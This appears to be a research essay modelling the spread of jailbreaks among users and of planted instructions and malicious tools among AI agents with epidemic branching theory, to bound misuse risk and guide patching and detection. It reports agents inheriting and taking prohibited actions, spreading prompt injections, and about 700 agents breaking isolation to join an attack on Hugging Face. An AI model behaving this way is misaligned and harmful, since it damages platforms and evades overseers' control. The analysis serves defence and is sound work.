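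### When popularity makes a technique more contagious

In an ordinary epidemic model, every contact with an infected person carries the same risk, and one contact can be enough. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call this a simple contagion. In a complex contagion, people adopt a behaviour only after contact with at least two different adopters, so the number of sources matters as well as the number of exposures. In a simple contagion, if each conversation with a friend has a 10 per cent chance of persuading someone, ten conversations have a 65 per cent chance (own calculation). But someone who needs two sources will never adopt because of that friend alone, however often they talk.

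Centola and Macy give several reasons why people might wait for a second source. Some behaviours, such as going on strike, are worthwhile only if others join in. People may doubt that an innovation works until they see others using it, or worry about being shunned if they go first. Excitement can also build in a crowd.

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested how this affects spread by placing 1,528 people in 12 online networks and giving each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Whenever someone joined a health forum, their buddies got an email inviting them to join. In half of the networks, a person's buddies were often buddies of one another, so several people could invite the same person. In the other half, the links were random and the invitations overlapped much less.

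The forum reached 53.8 per cent of people in the clustered networks and 38.3 per cent in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. If every invitation had had the same effect, the random networks should have done better, because their invitations went to more new people. A second invitation made people significantly more likely to join, and a third had a smaller additional effect. Later invitations had no significant effect, perhaps because few people received that many.

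Some people joined after a single invitation, because each network started with one person and the first recruit could have heard from only one buddy. Joining the forum was therefore not a complex contagion in the strict sense, but even this milder effect invalidates the upper bound.

Suppose people have a 5 per cent chance of adopting a technique when one adopter tells them about it and, if they don't adopt it then, a 25 per cent chance when a second adopter does. Two adopters who each tell ten different people recruit one person between them on average, so R is 0.5 and the technique should die out. If they tell the same ten people, they recruit about 2.9 (own calculation). Overlapping contacts, which count as wasted in the branching tree, are therefore the most effective ones here.

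If we assumed the 25 per cent chance for every exposure, the bound would hold again. But R would then be 2.5, and the bound on the chance of take-off from one start would be 93 per cent (own calculation), which is too high to be of much use.

*Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion* (Dodds and Watts, 2004) presents a model that covers both kinds of contagion. At each step, everyone meets one random person, and anyone who meets an infected person may receive a dose of random size. People remember the doses from the last T steps and become infected once the total reaches their own threshold. The contagion's behaviour depends on P₁, the chance that one dose is enough to infect a random person, and P₂, the chance that two doses are.

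If P₂ is no more than twice P₁, the contagion behaves like an ordinary disease, with a single threshold that doesn't depend on how many people have it at the start. If P₂ is more than twice P₁, some contagions die out if they start small but take off if they start large. If P₁ is below 1/T, a contagion that starts small always dies out, however easily people pass on doses.

In one of their examples, a contagion that starts with 17.4 per cent of the population dies out, while one that starts with 17.5 per cent persists and ends up infecting 90 per cent. One dose infects about 14 per cent of people and two doses infect about 61 per cent, so R is about 0.62. With that R, the formula m/(1 − R) would limit total infections to 46 per cent of the population (own calculation).

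Few jailbreaks will start with 17.5 per cent of a chatbot's users. But the relevant population may be a forum with a few thousand members, where one popular post can reach that share. The share needed at the start also shrinks towards zero as R approaches 1. *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion* (2017) shows that at this point even a small initial group can set off explosive spread, although it warns that comparing P₂ with twice P₁ is too simple a test in more complicated models.

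When one person shares a technique in a large, evenly mixed population, the ordinary extinction probability is still a good approximation, because early adopters rarely reach the same person twice. On a forum, members can encounter the technique a second time almost immediately because they see the same posts.

Centola and Macy also argue that complex contagions travel poorly between communities, because a single link between two groups provides only one source. But this may not confine a jailbreak to the forum where it began. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that links between distant groups still speed up the spread if people occasionally adopt with fewer sources than they normally need.

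### Is one exposure enough for a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a piece of text, so it can be passed on as information, and Centola and Macy themselves say that one source is almost always enough for that. Users can also paste a jailbreak into a chatbot and see within a minute whether it works, so they have little reason to wait for others to vouch for it. They also gain little from using a jailbreak that many others use, since wide sharing makes a patch more likely.

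The Tensor Trust log supports this objection, because some players evidently needed to see an attack work only once before reusing it. The study didn't test whether a second exposure would have persuaded more players.

A field experiment on a different product suggests that signals from several friends might reinforce each other as a jailbreak spreads. *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) studied a nationwide marketing campaign that encouraged either one or two of a person's friends, chosen at random, to share a coupon for mobile data. It found that the signals from two friends amplified each other, and concluded that the spread "cannot be understood as independent cascades". Using a coupon costs little and carries little social risk, so reinforcement doesn't seem to be limited to costly behaviour such as striking. No comparable experiment on jailbreaks seems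 to exist.

Popularity probably matters more when people can see others engaging in the misuse. During the Grok trend, a user might have scrolled past dozens of people requesting sexualised images and concluded that doing so was acceptable. But the surge could also have happened because so many people saw the requests, even if each exposure had the same effect.

Rankings by votes, such as JailbreakChat's, can also make popular jailbreaks more popular. Piet and colleagues used the site's archived vote counts to simulate which jailbreaks people tried each day. They assumed that novices choose jailbreaks in proportion to their votes and that experienced users choose them in proportion to how fast they are gaining votes. Because the simulation assumes that votes guide users' choices, the resulting dataset can't show whether votes attracted adopters. They also treated the day a jailbreak's votes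 peaked as its first appearance and ignored everything before it, which removes the early phase, when most chains would die out.

Even if novices choose jailbreaks in proportion to votes, R doesn't have to rise with popularity. Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors a week and its jailbreaks have 10,000 votes in total. Each vote then brings 0.1 visitors a week, whether the jailbreak has ten votes or a thousand. The bound fails when popular jailbreaks get more than their proportional share of visitors, which seems likely on a page that people read from the top. If doubling a jailbreak's votes moves it to first place and brings ten times as many visitors, it gets five times as many visitors per vote, and an R of 0.4 could become 2 (own calculation).

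Most people who would ever use a jailbreak that visibly works probably need to see it only once. Rankings and public trends are more plausible reasons than repeated exposure for R to rise. A provider could check for their effect by measuring whether adoption per existing adopter goes up as a technique becomes popular.

### When somebody improves the technique

A pathogen that spreads poorly between people can still cause an epidemic if it mutates to spread more easily before it dies out. *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003) showed that the chance of this can rise sharply as R increases, even while R is still below 1, because longer chains of transmission give the pathogen more opportunities to mutate.

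The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak that people rewrite. Suppose that it has an R of 0.8. A chain from one start then has 1/(1 − R), or 5, adopters on average. One of them is the original sharer, so the jailbreak passes between people R/(1 − R), or 4, times. If each pass has a 1 per cent chance of producing a variant with an R of 1.5, the chain produces 0.04 such variants on average. With Poisson offspring, each variant has a 58 per cent chance of taking off, so

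P(take-off) ≤ 4 × 0.01 × 0.58 ≈ 2.3 per cent

for each start. Over 100 independent starts, the chance that at least one leads to a take-off is about 90 per cent (own calculation). The ordinary theorem, applied to the original jailbreak alone, would put it at zero.

The 2.3 per cent is a ceiling because the average number of variants that take off can't be smaller than the chance that at least one does. To find the exact figure, let q₁ be the extinction probability for a chain that starts with the original, q₂ the one for the variant, and μ the chance of alteration per pass. Each pass creates a new original with probability 1 − μ and a variant with probability μ, so for Poisson offspring

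q₁ = exp(−R[1 − (1 − μ)q₁ − μq₂]).

Solving this gives a 2.1 per cent chance of take-off per start and 88 per cent over 100 starts (own calculation).

The R of the original jailbreak has a large effect on the ceiling, as these figures for the same variant and the same 1 per cent chance of alteration show (own calculation):

| R of the original | Average number of passes | Ceiling for one start | Ceiling for 100 starts |
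|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.2% | over 99% |

Breban and Schneider (2024), in *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, find that the original pathogen's R affects the chance of an epidemic more than the mutation rate or the mutant's own R. In the example, even a variant certain to take off would raise the ceiling only from 2.3 to 4 per cent, less than raising the original's R from 0.8 to 0.9 would. A provider could therefore reduce the risk from future variants by slowing the spread of a jailbreak that already looks likely to die out. Their formula for rare mutations also has 1 − R in the denominator, and they caution that it fails when R is very close to 1.

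Uneven spreading lowers the ceilings. With a k of 0.1, the variant has a 7 per cent chance of taking off, and the ceilings fall to 0.27 per cent for one start and 24 per cent for 100. The danger also falls if a successful variant requires several changes. *Pathogen evolution in the emergence of infectious disease outbreaks*, a guide to software based on the model by Antia and colleagues, covers the case in which the intermediate versions spread no better than the original. If the jailbreak needs two changes in a row, each with a 1 per cent chance per pass, the ceiling with Poisson offspring is 0.09 per cent for one start and 9 per cent for 100 (own calculation).

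Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, extend the theory to any offspring distribution and any pattern of mutations. Each version of the jailbreak has its own equation for q, and a modeller solves the equations together. The extinction theorem therefore still holds with variants, but the modeller needs an R for every version, including versions nobody has written yet.

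Changes can also make extinction more likely, because many of them ruin the technique. Alexander and Day found that a higher mutation rate usually increases the risk of spread, but not always when harmful mutations are possible. If a quarter of the people who receive the jailbreak get a garbled copy that doesn't work, R falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the ceiling on the chance of wide spread from one start falls from 2.3 to 1.2 per cent (own calculation).

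The 1 per cent chance of a better variant is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. People often rewrite techniques, as the players of Tensor Trust did, but most of their changes probably made little difference to how well a text spread.

Unlike mutations, changes to a jailbreak can be deliberate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind FAR.AI's ranking, compared random combinations of known techniques with combinations chosen by experts. Expert guidance produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in both susceptible models, and those jailbreaks were more likely to work in several domains. One skilled person in a chain of sharing could therefore matter more than hundreds who copy and paste. Alexander and Day similarly found that even a small chance of a large jump, such as two pathogens exchanging genes, can have a dramatic effect.

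A provider can measure how well a technique tolerates rewording. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a measure called variant sensitivity, which is the best variant's success rate minus the average variant's, divided by the best rate. If the best variant succeeds on 80 per cent of harmful requests and the average one on 20 per cent, sensitivity is 0.75, and most rewording would weaken the technique. If the average is 76 per cent, sensitivity is only 0.05, and most rewording would have little effect. The paper also recommends that defenders prioritise patches by the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. Two variants that each succeed on half of the requests may together succeed on all of them.

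### When a patch stops every chain at once

The usual way to calculate the chance that several separate starts all die out is to multiply their extinction probabilities. This assumes, as *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* states, that the chains from different infected people are independent. A patch breaks that assumption because it affects everyone who uses the model.

Suppose that fifty people start sharing a jailbreak with an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.1, so that each chain has a 93 per cent chance of dying out if the model is not patched. Suppose also that there is a 50 per cent chance that the provider patches the model before any chain has grown, which ends all fifty. Without a patch, the chance that all fifty die out is 3 per cent, so the overall chance is about 52 per cent. Treating the chains as independent would mean averaging the extinction probability over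 both cases, which gives 96.6 per cent per chain, and raising it to the fiftieth power, which gives only 18 per cent (own calculation).

The independent calculation puts the chance of at least one take-off at 82 per cent, when it is really 48 per cent. It assumes that whether the provider patches the technique is decided at random for each chain separately, in which case some of the fifty would almost certainly escape. The calculation also overstates the chance for other events that affect all chains alike, because q⁵⁰ is convex in q, so its average is at least the fiftieth power of the average q. The independent figure is therefore still a valid upper bound, though a loose one.

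The average number of take-offs is about 1.7 in both calculations. With shared patches, half of the cases have none and the other half average 3.4 (own calculation). Linked chains are therefore no reassurance to a provider worried about total misuse, and not just about whether any jailbreak takes off.

A later patch can still limit the number of adopters. In the earlier example with an R of 1.5 and a two-day doubling time, an average of about 380 people have adopted the technique after two weeks and 49,000 after four. If a patch is certain to end all sharing by the end of the fourth week, Markov's inequality caps the chance of a million adoptions from one start at about 5 per cent, however unevenly people share (own calculation). The provider would have to meet that deadline even though a technique can circulate for weeks before its growth becomes visible.

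There seem to be no published figures on how long providers usually take to respond. Anthropic took 19 days to restore Fable 5, and X first restricted Grok's image generation about ten days after the editing feature appeared. Neither case is typical, because governments were involved in the Fable 5 case and no jailbreak was needed in Grok's.

Developers look for jailbreaks by attacking their own models and by relying on outside testers, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington. By January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on an Anthropic defence without finding a universal jailbreak, although they still found narrower ones. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer. This can delay a patch, because the provider may not know that one is needed.

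Once a provider knows about an attack, it can sometimes block it completely. The security company Penligent describes an OpenAI test in which one automated attack succeeded 10 per cent of the time before additional safeguards were added and never afterwards. As the company points out, this doesn't mean that unknown attacks will also fail.

### Detectors that learn from new jailbreaks

A detector that checks prompts before they reach the model is easier to update than the model itself. Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of their 2023 data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent, because the jailbreaks in circulation had changed.

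They then tried retraining it every week without human help. The detector labelled each week's prompts, and the researchers trained the next version as if all those labels were correct. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts, weekly retraining cut the average miss rate from about 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Retraining with correct human labels did no better. (Even that false-alarm rate would mean 100,000 mistakes a day for a chatbot that receives 100 million harmless prompts.)

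The method needs enough labelled data at the start. With one week of initial data instead of a month, and a looser limit of 0.3 per cent on false alarms, the version retrained weekly missed 2.7 per cent of jailbreaks. The version retrained monthly missed 4.4 per cent, hardly better than the 4.5 per cent missed by a detector that was never retrained.

Retraining also relies on new jailbreaks resembling old ones. When Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two types of automated attack that weren't in the dataset, it caught only 10 and 14 per cent of the successful attempts. A second system caught 51 and 79 per cent. It looks for harmful replies, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and tests whether that jailbreak works with other harmful requests. An analyst could then add the new attack to the detector's training data.

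A detector that misses a particular wording will probably miss it every time, so that jailbreak keeps nearly its full R, and users will pass on the wording that still works. Multiplying R by the detector's average miss rate would therefore be wrong. If the detector missed 5.5 per cent of attempts at random, an R of 1.5 would fall to about 0.08 (own calculation). The average miss rate mostly shows how many jailbreaks a detector stops, and is a poor guide to how well the remaining ones spread.

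The low miss rates may also be optimistic. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers neither know about the detector nor adapt to it. About 3,000 of their 3,900 jailbreak samples came from 76 exploits, chosen by the simulated votes and combined with different harmful requests. Each exploit appears about 40 times on average (own calculation), which makes it easier for a retrained detector to recognise.

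### Patches and updates that leave some chains alive

A provider's patch protects only its own models. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that researchers in Italy used one technique to get past the safeguards of 31 AI systems. If one company blocked it, people could keep using it on other companies' systems and sharing it.

A patch also can't reach already downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Suppose a technique has an R of 1.5 and works on both a hosted model and an open-weight one. After the provider patches the hosted model, only users of the open-weight model can still adopt the technique. If they make up 40 per cent of each adopter's recruits, R falls to 0.6 and the technique dies out, but R stays above 1 if they make up more than two thirds (own calculation). People who run open-weight models can often remove the refusals altogether, though,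 so they have less need for a jailbreak.

A new model can end chains of sharing even if nobody meant to patch the jailbreak. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Only 4.7 per cent worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and 6.7 per cent worked at most one time in ten on every model. The other 88.6 per cent were less consistent. A jailbreak that worked reliably on one model was more likely to work on another if both came from the same base model, the version developers start from before further training. An update that keeps the base model may therefore leave more old jailbreaks working than one that replaces it.

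Newer models are usually harder to jailbreak with published methods. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 such methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that success rates generally fell with each generation. Some small models also resisted the jailbreaks, but often because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions.

However, resistance to jailbreaks can fall again in later models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to automated attacks improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but that Fable 5.1 lost most of the gain. Resistance can also improve for only one kind of misuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains it found at least about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that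 jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests.

An R measured on one version of a model may therefore be too low for the next version, or for other kinds of request on the same version. A bound meant to hold through an update has to use the highest R that any version in the period will allow. Otherwise, the provider has to recalculate the bound after each release.

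Patches also give people a reason to create variants. Suppose a patch disables a jailbreak that 10,000 people were using, and one in a thousand of them finds and shares a rewording that works. If each of those ten or so new versions has an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.1, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one takes off (own calculation). Disease models usually assume a constant mutation rate, but here the rate would jump just after the provider patched the original.

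## Does spread between AI agents fit the theory better?

A jailbreak spreads between people only if they decide to try it and then to share it. An AI agent can pick up a harmful instruction just by reading a document its user asked it to summarise. It may then copy the instruction into the next document it writes without anyone choosing to spread it, which is much closer to how a disease spreads. Researchers can also log everything that simulated agents read and write, and rerun an outbreak from the same starting point, which they can't do with people.

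Agents take up harmful behaviour from one another easily. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* reports tests of four AI systems on 20 simulated workplace tasks. In ordinary versions of the tasks, the systems took a prohibited action at most 5 per cent of the time. When they inherited a task that another agent had steered towards the prohibited action, they took that action 40 to 95 per cent of the time. That was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when a user asked for it outright. The tests covered a single step, so they don't show whether the recipients would have passed the behaviour on to other agents.

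The outbreaks described below involve planted instructions, malicious code and manipulated images, not jailbreaks that people share. Their R values can't be used as estimates of R for a shared jailbreak, but the outbreaks can be used to test the theory with measured inputs.

### Assistants that exchange documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, from September 2026, simulated groups of people who each had a personal AI assistant. The assistants had private memories and couldn't message one another. They read, wrote and edited documents only when their users asked. The researchers planted harmful instructions in a document and tracked which assistants stored them and passed them on.

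Most of the experiments used 36 small worlds of 3 to 12 assistants, with one planted document in each. The chance that a clean assistant became infected after reading an infected document ranged from 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18 to 55 per cent of the documents that clean assistants read were infected, so limited exposure held the spread back more than resistance did.

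The researchers then built three worlds of 30 assistants, with three planted documents in each, and ran four models once in each world. In these 12 runs, the infection reached 60 to 100 per cent of the assistants. Those infected in the first 15 time steps infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. Over the full runs, 53 per cent of infected assistants infected nobody, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. This is partly because assistants infected late had little time left and few uninfected assistants to infect. But 43 per cent of those infected in the first 30 steps also infected nobody.

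The last column of this table gives the extinction probability, calculated from R and k as for human adopters (own calculation):

| Model | Early R | k | Assistants reached | Extinction from one start (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | over 1,000 | 60–80% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 1.18 | 90–100% | 61% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.37 | 77–97% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.62 | 90–100% | 71% |

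The infection's R was highest among Kimi assistants and lowest among Luna assistants. Even so, a chain among Kimi assistants is more likely to die out early, because a few of them did most of the spreading. Luna assistants spread the infection about evenly, and none infected more than three others.

These inputs are shaky. The researchers call them indicative because each model had only three runs and 19 to 30 early infections. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early R would fall from 2.12 to about 1.4 (own calculation). The researchers also had to infer who infected whom, so they attributed each infection to the last document the assistant had read from an infected source. In 23 of the 24 cases where they had separately checked that document, it did carry the infection. The values of k seem to cover late infections as well as early ones, which would make early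 spreading look more uneven than it was and make q too high.

With three starts per run, the calculated probabilities imply that about three of the 12 outbreaks should have died out, and that the chance of none dying out was about 2 per cent (own calculation). In fact none died out, but the researchers had designed the large worlds to prevent it, for instance by giving every assistant at least two separate documents through which the infection could arrive. We therefore can't use the 12 runs to estimate how often an outbreak would die out in an ordinary office.

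The small worlds provide a better check, and the theory does well for Luna but badly for DeepSeek. With the values in the table, the first infected assistant should infect at least one other 73 per cent of the time for Luna and 55 per cent for DeepSeek. In the runs where any assistant became infected, the infection reached a second step 71 per cent of the time for Luna and 93 per cent for DeepSeek (own calculation). The mismatch is probably because the first assistant wasn't typical. It became infected early in the run, and the researchers had made sure that a chain of documents led from it to every other assistant. A simple branching process assumes that the first adopter is like all the others. If popular authors tend to be the first to share a jailbreak, an R and k measured on ordinary users would understate its chance of take-off in the same way.

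### Lineages that seemed dead

The most important finding for the extinction results is that some chains restarted after they appeared to have ended. In one run with GPT-OSS-120B, the lineage from one planted document infected no assistants for 23 time steps, nearly half the run, and then infected five more, although nobody had planted anything new. The lineage's infected documents were still in circulation, and users eventually asked other assistants to read them.

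In a DeepSeek run, the first assistant to read a planted document didn't become infected, so that introduction seemed to have failed. But three other assistants later became infected by reading the same document, and they and the assistants infected downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. In another run, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 steps. The median delay between the writing of an infected document and an infection from it was only three steps, so an observer who relied on that delay would have concluded too early that such chains had ended.

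The extinction theorem can handle this if the documents count as part of the chain, much as R has to include everyone who learns a jailbreak from an old post. Infected assistants then produce infected documents, which infect more assistants, and the chain is extinct only when no assistant is infected and no infected document will be opened again. Suppose each infected assistant writes two infected documents, and each document infects 0.8 readers on average, so that R is 1.6. If the operator wipes every assistant's memory just after 20 infected assistants have written 40 documents, the number of infected assistants drops to zero, but the unread documents will infect about 32 more (own calculation). With 32 new infections and an R of 1.6, take-off is close to certain unless the operator also removes the documents.

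An operator who controls the document store can at least search it, which a chatbot provider can't do with private messages between its users. *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests screening the most widely read documents first, since they cause much of the spread.

### When the predicted R is wrong

*EVOMAL* directly tests a branching process in coding agents that write small software tools, save them in a library and consult it when they write new ones. An agent that finds a malicious tool there may imitate it, which adds another malicious tool to the library. The researchers planted eight such tools, withdrew them after the first round of tasks and followed the agents' own copies for five more rounds.

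They predicted R for each of six models by multiplying three measurements: how often agents would find a copy, how often they would imitate it, and what fraction of copies would stay in the library. All six predictions were above 1, from 1.3 to 7.3. In the experiment, the share of tasks that produced a new malicious tool nearly doubled with one model, rose by a fifth with another, stayed about level with a third, halved with a fourth and fell by at least 97 per cent with the other two. One of those last two had a predicted R of 5.5.

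The researchers measured how often agents would find each copy when the library held no other copies. In the real runs, many tools competed for the five places in each set of search results. With the two models whose outbreaks collapsed, agents found none of their own malicious copies in 765 tasks per model. Competition of this kind makes a measured R too high, so an upper bound based on it errs on the safe side.

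Another measurement suggests that the upper bound could understate the chance of wide spread. For three of the four models whose copies kept appearing, agents imitated the copies 34 to 44 per cent more often than they imitated the planted originals. The bound holds only if the average number of offspring never rises, so an R estimated from the original's spread could be too low. The same problem might arise with a jailbreak that users gradually reword into their own style.

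*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured transmission one step at a time. An agent carrying an idea, such as the supremacy of AI or a love of whales, chatted with a clean agent, and the researchers checked whether the clean agent had saved the idea along with a reason to pass it on. If this happens in a fraction p of meetings, the idea tends to grow when each agent meets more than 1/p others, which makes R greater than 1. The experiment ran the same number of meetings at every step, however few agents had caught the idea in the previous step. This is a good way to estimate p, but it doesn't show how often small chains would die out by chance.

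The ideas often changed as they spread. A message about American dominance turned into one about the agents' hardware and operating system. Agents passed on the diluted versions just as readily, so a count of infected agents would have suggested a strong outbreak even after most of the original content was gone. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune. An operator can add such a warning to every agent at once, which, like a patch, would stop all the chains at the same time.

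### An equation with no early extinction

Much of the work on jailbreaks that spread between agents uses an equation from Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*. They simulated up to a million agents that chat in random pairs and store the images they receive. In each round, half of the agents ask questions and the other half answer. A questioner that carries a manipulated image infects a clean partner with probability β, and each carrier recovers with probability γ. If cₜ is the share of carriers in round t, the share in the next round is

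cₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)cₜ + ½βcₜ(1 − cₜ).

The first term is the carriers that don't recover. The second is the new infections, and it contains a half because only half of the agents are questioners. When carriers are rare, each one produces ½β new carriers a round for an average of 1/γ rounds, so R is β/(2γ) (own calculation). The infection grows if β is greater than 2γ, which is the condition that R is above 1. It stops growing when new infections and recoveries balance, at a share of

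1 − 2γ/β, or 1 − 1/R.

This is a permanent level and not a final size, because agents that recover can catch the infection again.

With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.2, R is 2 and the equation leads to 50 per cent of agents from any positive start, even a single carrier among a million. But a real single carrier has a 12 per cent chance of recovering in the first round without infecting anyone. It has a 56 per cent chance of leaving one carrier, either itself or its partner, and a 32 per cent chance of leaving two. The extinction probability therefore satisfies

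q = 0.12 + 0.56q + 0.32q²

and is 37.5 per cent (own calculation). Because Gu and colleagues worked with averages, their equation misses these extinctions, as the differential equations for human spread do.

The omission made little difference to their experiments. An image stayed in an agent's memory until newer ones pushed it out, so a carrier had several chances to pass it on. In the million-agent simulations, one infected agent led to nearly complete infection within 27 to 31 rounds. The equation is much less suitable for a weaker attack or for a defence that catches most carriers early.

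Researchers still use the equation. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) state in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* that if β is greater than 2γ, infection keeps rising until it is widespread. That claim is too strong, because the share of agents infected at the steady state can be small. With β at 0.42 and γ at 0.2, it is under 5 per cent (own calculation). In their defence, each agent simulates its own future chats, looks for signs of infection and deletes the suspect images. This cut the highest cumulative infection rate from over 95 per cent to below 5.5 per cent. In the equation, such a defence raises γ and lowers β, so it could push R below 1. Even if R stayed slightly above 1, the defence would make early extinction more likely, which the equation can't show.

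### Does exposure set an upper limit?

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) applied an epidemic model to Moltbook, a social network where every account belongs to an AI agent. They searched 370,737 posts from the site's first 12 days for mentions of 47 capabilities. They estimated R at 2.33 for a group of harmless capabilities (including use of the programming language Python), 1.26 for a risky group (including prompt injection) and 3.53 for a "dual-use" group (including financial trading).

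Their formula is R = 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of capability-discussing agents that had mentioned something in the group. It rearranges the steady-state result above to solve for R. The formula can't produce a value below 1, as the researchers acknowledge. Even if every mention had been prompted by an agent's owner rather than copied from another agent, R would still come out above 1. The researchers also tested whether the timing of mentions looked like spreading. It did for the harmless and dual-use groups, but the timing for risky capabilities could easily have arisen by chance.

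The researchers also conclude that the spread is hard to suppress, because R stayed above 1 in every group even when they modelled a 70 per cent cut in transmission. They appear to have calculated these figures by reducing f and reapplying the same formula, which guarantees an R above 1. Under the rule they state, R should fall in proportion to transmission, to 0.70 for harmless capabilities and 0.38 for risky ones. Only the dual-use group would stay above 1, at 1.06 (own calculation).

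Their argument about exposure is more relevant to an upper bound: agents can't adopt a capability they have never encountered, so the rate of exposure limits how fast it can spread. This holds if agents can't get the capability any other way, but an owner could install it or an agent could work it out alone. The study also counted only agents that mentioned a technique, and many others may read about it without posting. It found 1,586 agents that mentioned prompt injection. If ten agents read about the technique for each one that mentioned it, and a fifth of those readers started using it, there would be 3,172 users, twice the supposed limit (own calculation).

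Exposure does bound spread when researchers log what agents read. In the large worlds of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 42 assistants never became infected, and according to the logs, 25 of them read no document known to be infected. The equivalent for jailbreaks among people would be a count of everyone who saw the technique, including in private messages, or discovered it independently.

Even complete logs may not reveal a family tree of transmission between agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared message board in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The board was a lasting common source, like a public web page. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* warns that agents could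 have converged on it without any contagion, because they had similar tasks or discovered it independently.

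## What bound can be defended, and what would it take to compute it?

The strongest bound that withstands the objections uses very little of the theory and requires two quantities. The first is A, the expected number of people who adopt the technique from outside the chain, through a widely read post, a fresh introduction or their own discovery. The second is R, an upper limit below 1 on the average number of new adopters each adopter produces, which must hold at every stage of the spread.

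Every adopter either counts towards A or is somebody's offspring, so the earlier formula m/(1 − R) still applies with A in place of m. The expected reach is at most A/(1 − R), and by Markov's inequality,

P(reach ≥ n) ≤ A/(n(1 − R)).

With A = 10,000 and R = 0.8, the expected reach is at most 50,000 people, and the chance of reaching a million is at most 5 per cent.

The bound still holds if the chains are not independent or if introductions arrive in bursts after a news story. But R has to account for growing popularity and for better variants of the jailbreak, which count as the same technique.

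### Most of the risk comes from outside the chain

The table gives the bound on the chance of reaching a million users (own calculation). An R of zero means nobody passes the technique on.

| Expected adopters from outside (A) | R = 0 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.8 | R = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 20% | 50% | no limit |

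Every chain in the table is certain to die out, yet the bound ranges from 0.01 per cent to no limit. With A at 10,000 and R at 0.8, stopping all sharing between users would lower the bound only from 5 to 1 per cent, while a tenfold rise in A would increase it from 5 to 50 per cent.

The 5 per cent figure also depends on how uncertain the number of outside adopters is. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that 200,000 people pick up the technique from a viral post, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number, A, is then 10,000, and the chance of reaching about a million people is about 5 per cent. If exactly 10,000 people were certain to start independent chains, the chance of a million adopters would be below one in 100,000, even with a k of 0.1 (own calculation). A provider with a good forecast of the number of outside adopters could therefore justify a much lower figure than 5 per cent.

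The provider has to add the probability that its assumptions are wrong to the bound it calculates. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that R will exceed 0.8 at some point, a calculated bound of 5 per cent becomes an overall bound of 15 per cent. Lowering the calculated bound to 0.1 per cent would still leave an overall bound of about 10 per cent.

### When R may be above 1

If R may be above 1, A/(1 − R) no longer gives a limit, and the provider has to rely on the extinction probability, q. The chance that at least one introduction takes off is at most the expected number of introductions multiplied by 1 − q. For R = 1.5 and k = 0.1, 1 − q is about 0.07, so keeping that chance below 5 per cent allows an average of only 0.7 introductions over the whole period. With Poisson offspring, it allows fewer than 0.09 (own calculation).

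A jailbreak that someone has shared has had one introduction, which already exceeds both limits. The calculation is more useful for a jailbreak that a researcher has reported privately. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one person leaks or rediscovers it before the provider patches it, the chance of take-off is 0.7 per cent with a k of 0.1 and 5.8 per cent with Poisson offspring (own calculation).

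*Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (Arino, Djuikem and Hurford, 2026) simulates a similar problem for a community that receives infected travellers. With a local R of 2, a single infected arrival led to an outbreak in about 33 per cent of simulations, and six arrivals did so in about 90 per cent. If six chains each independently had a 67 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that at least one would cause an outbreak would be 91 per cent (own calculation).

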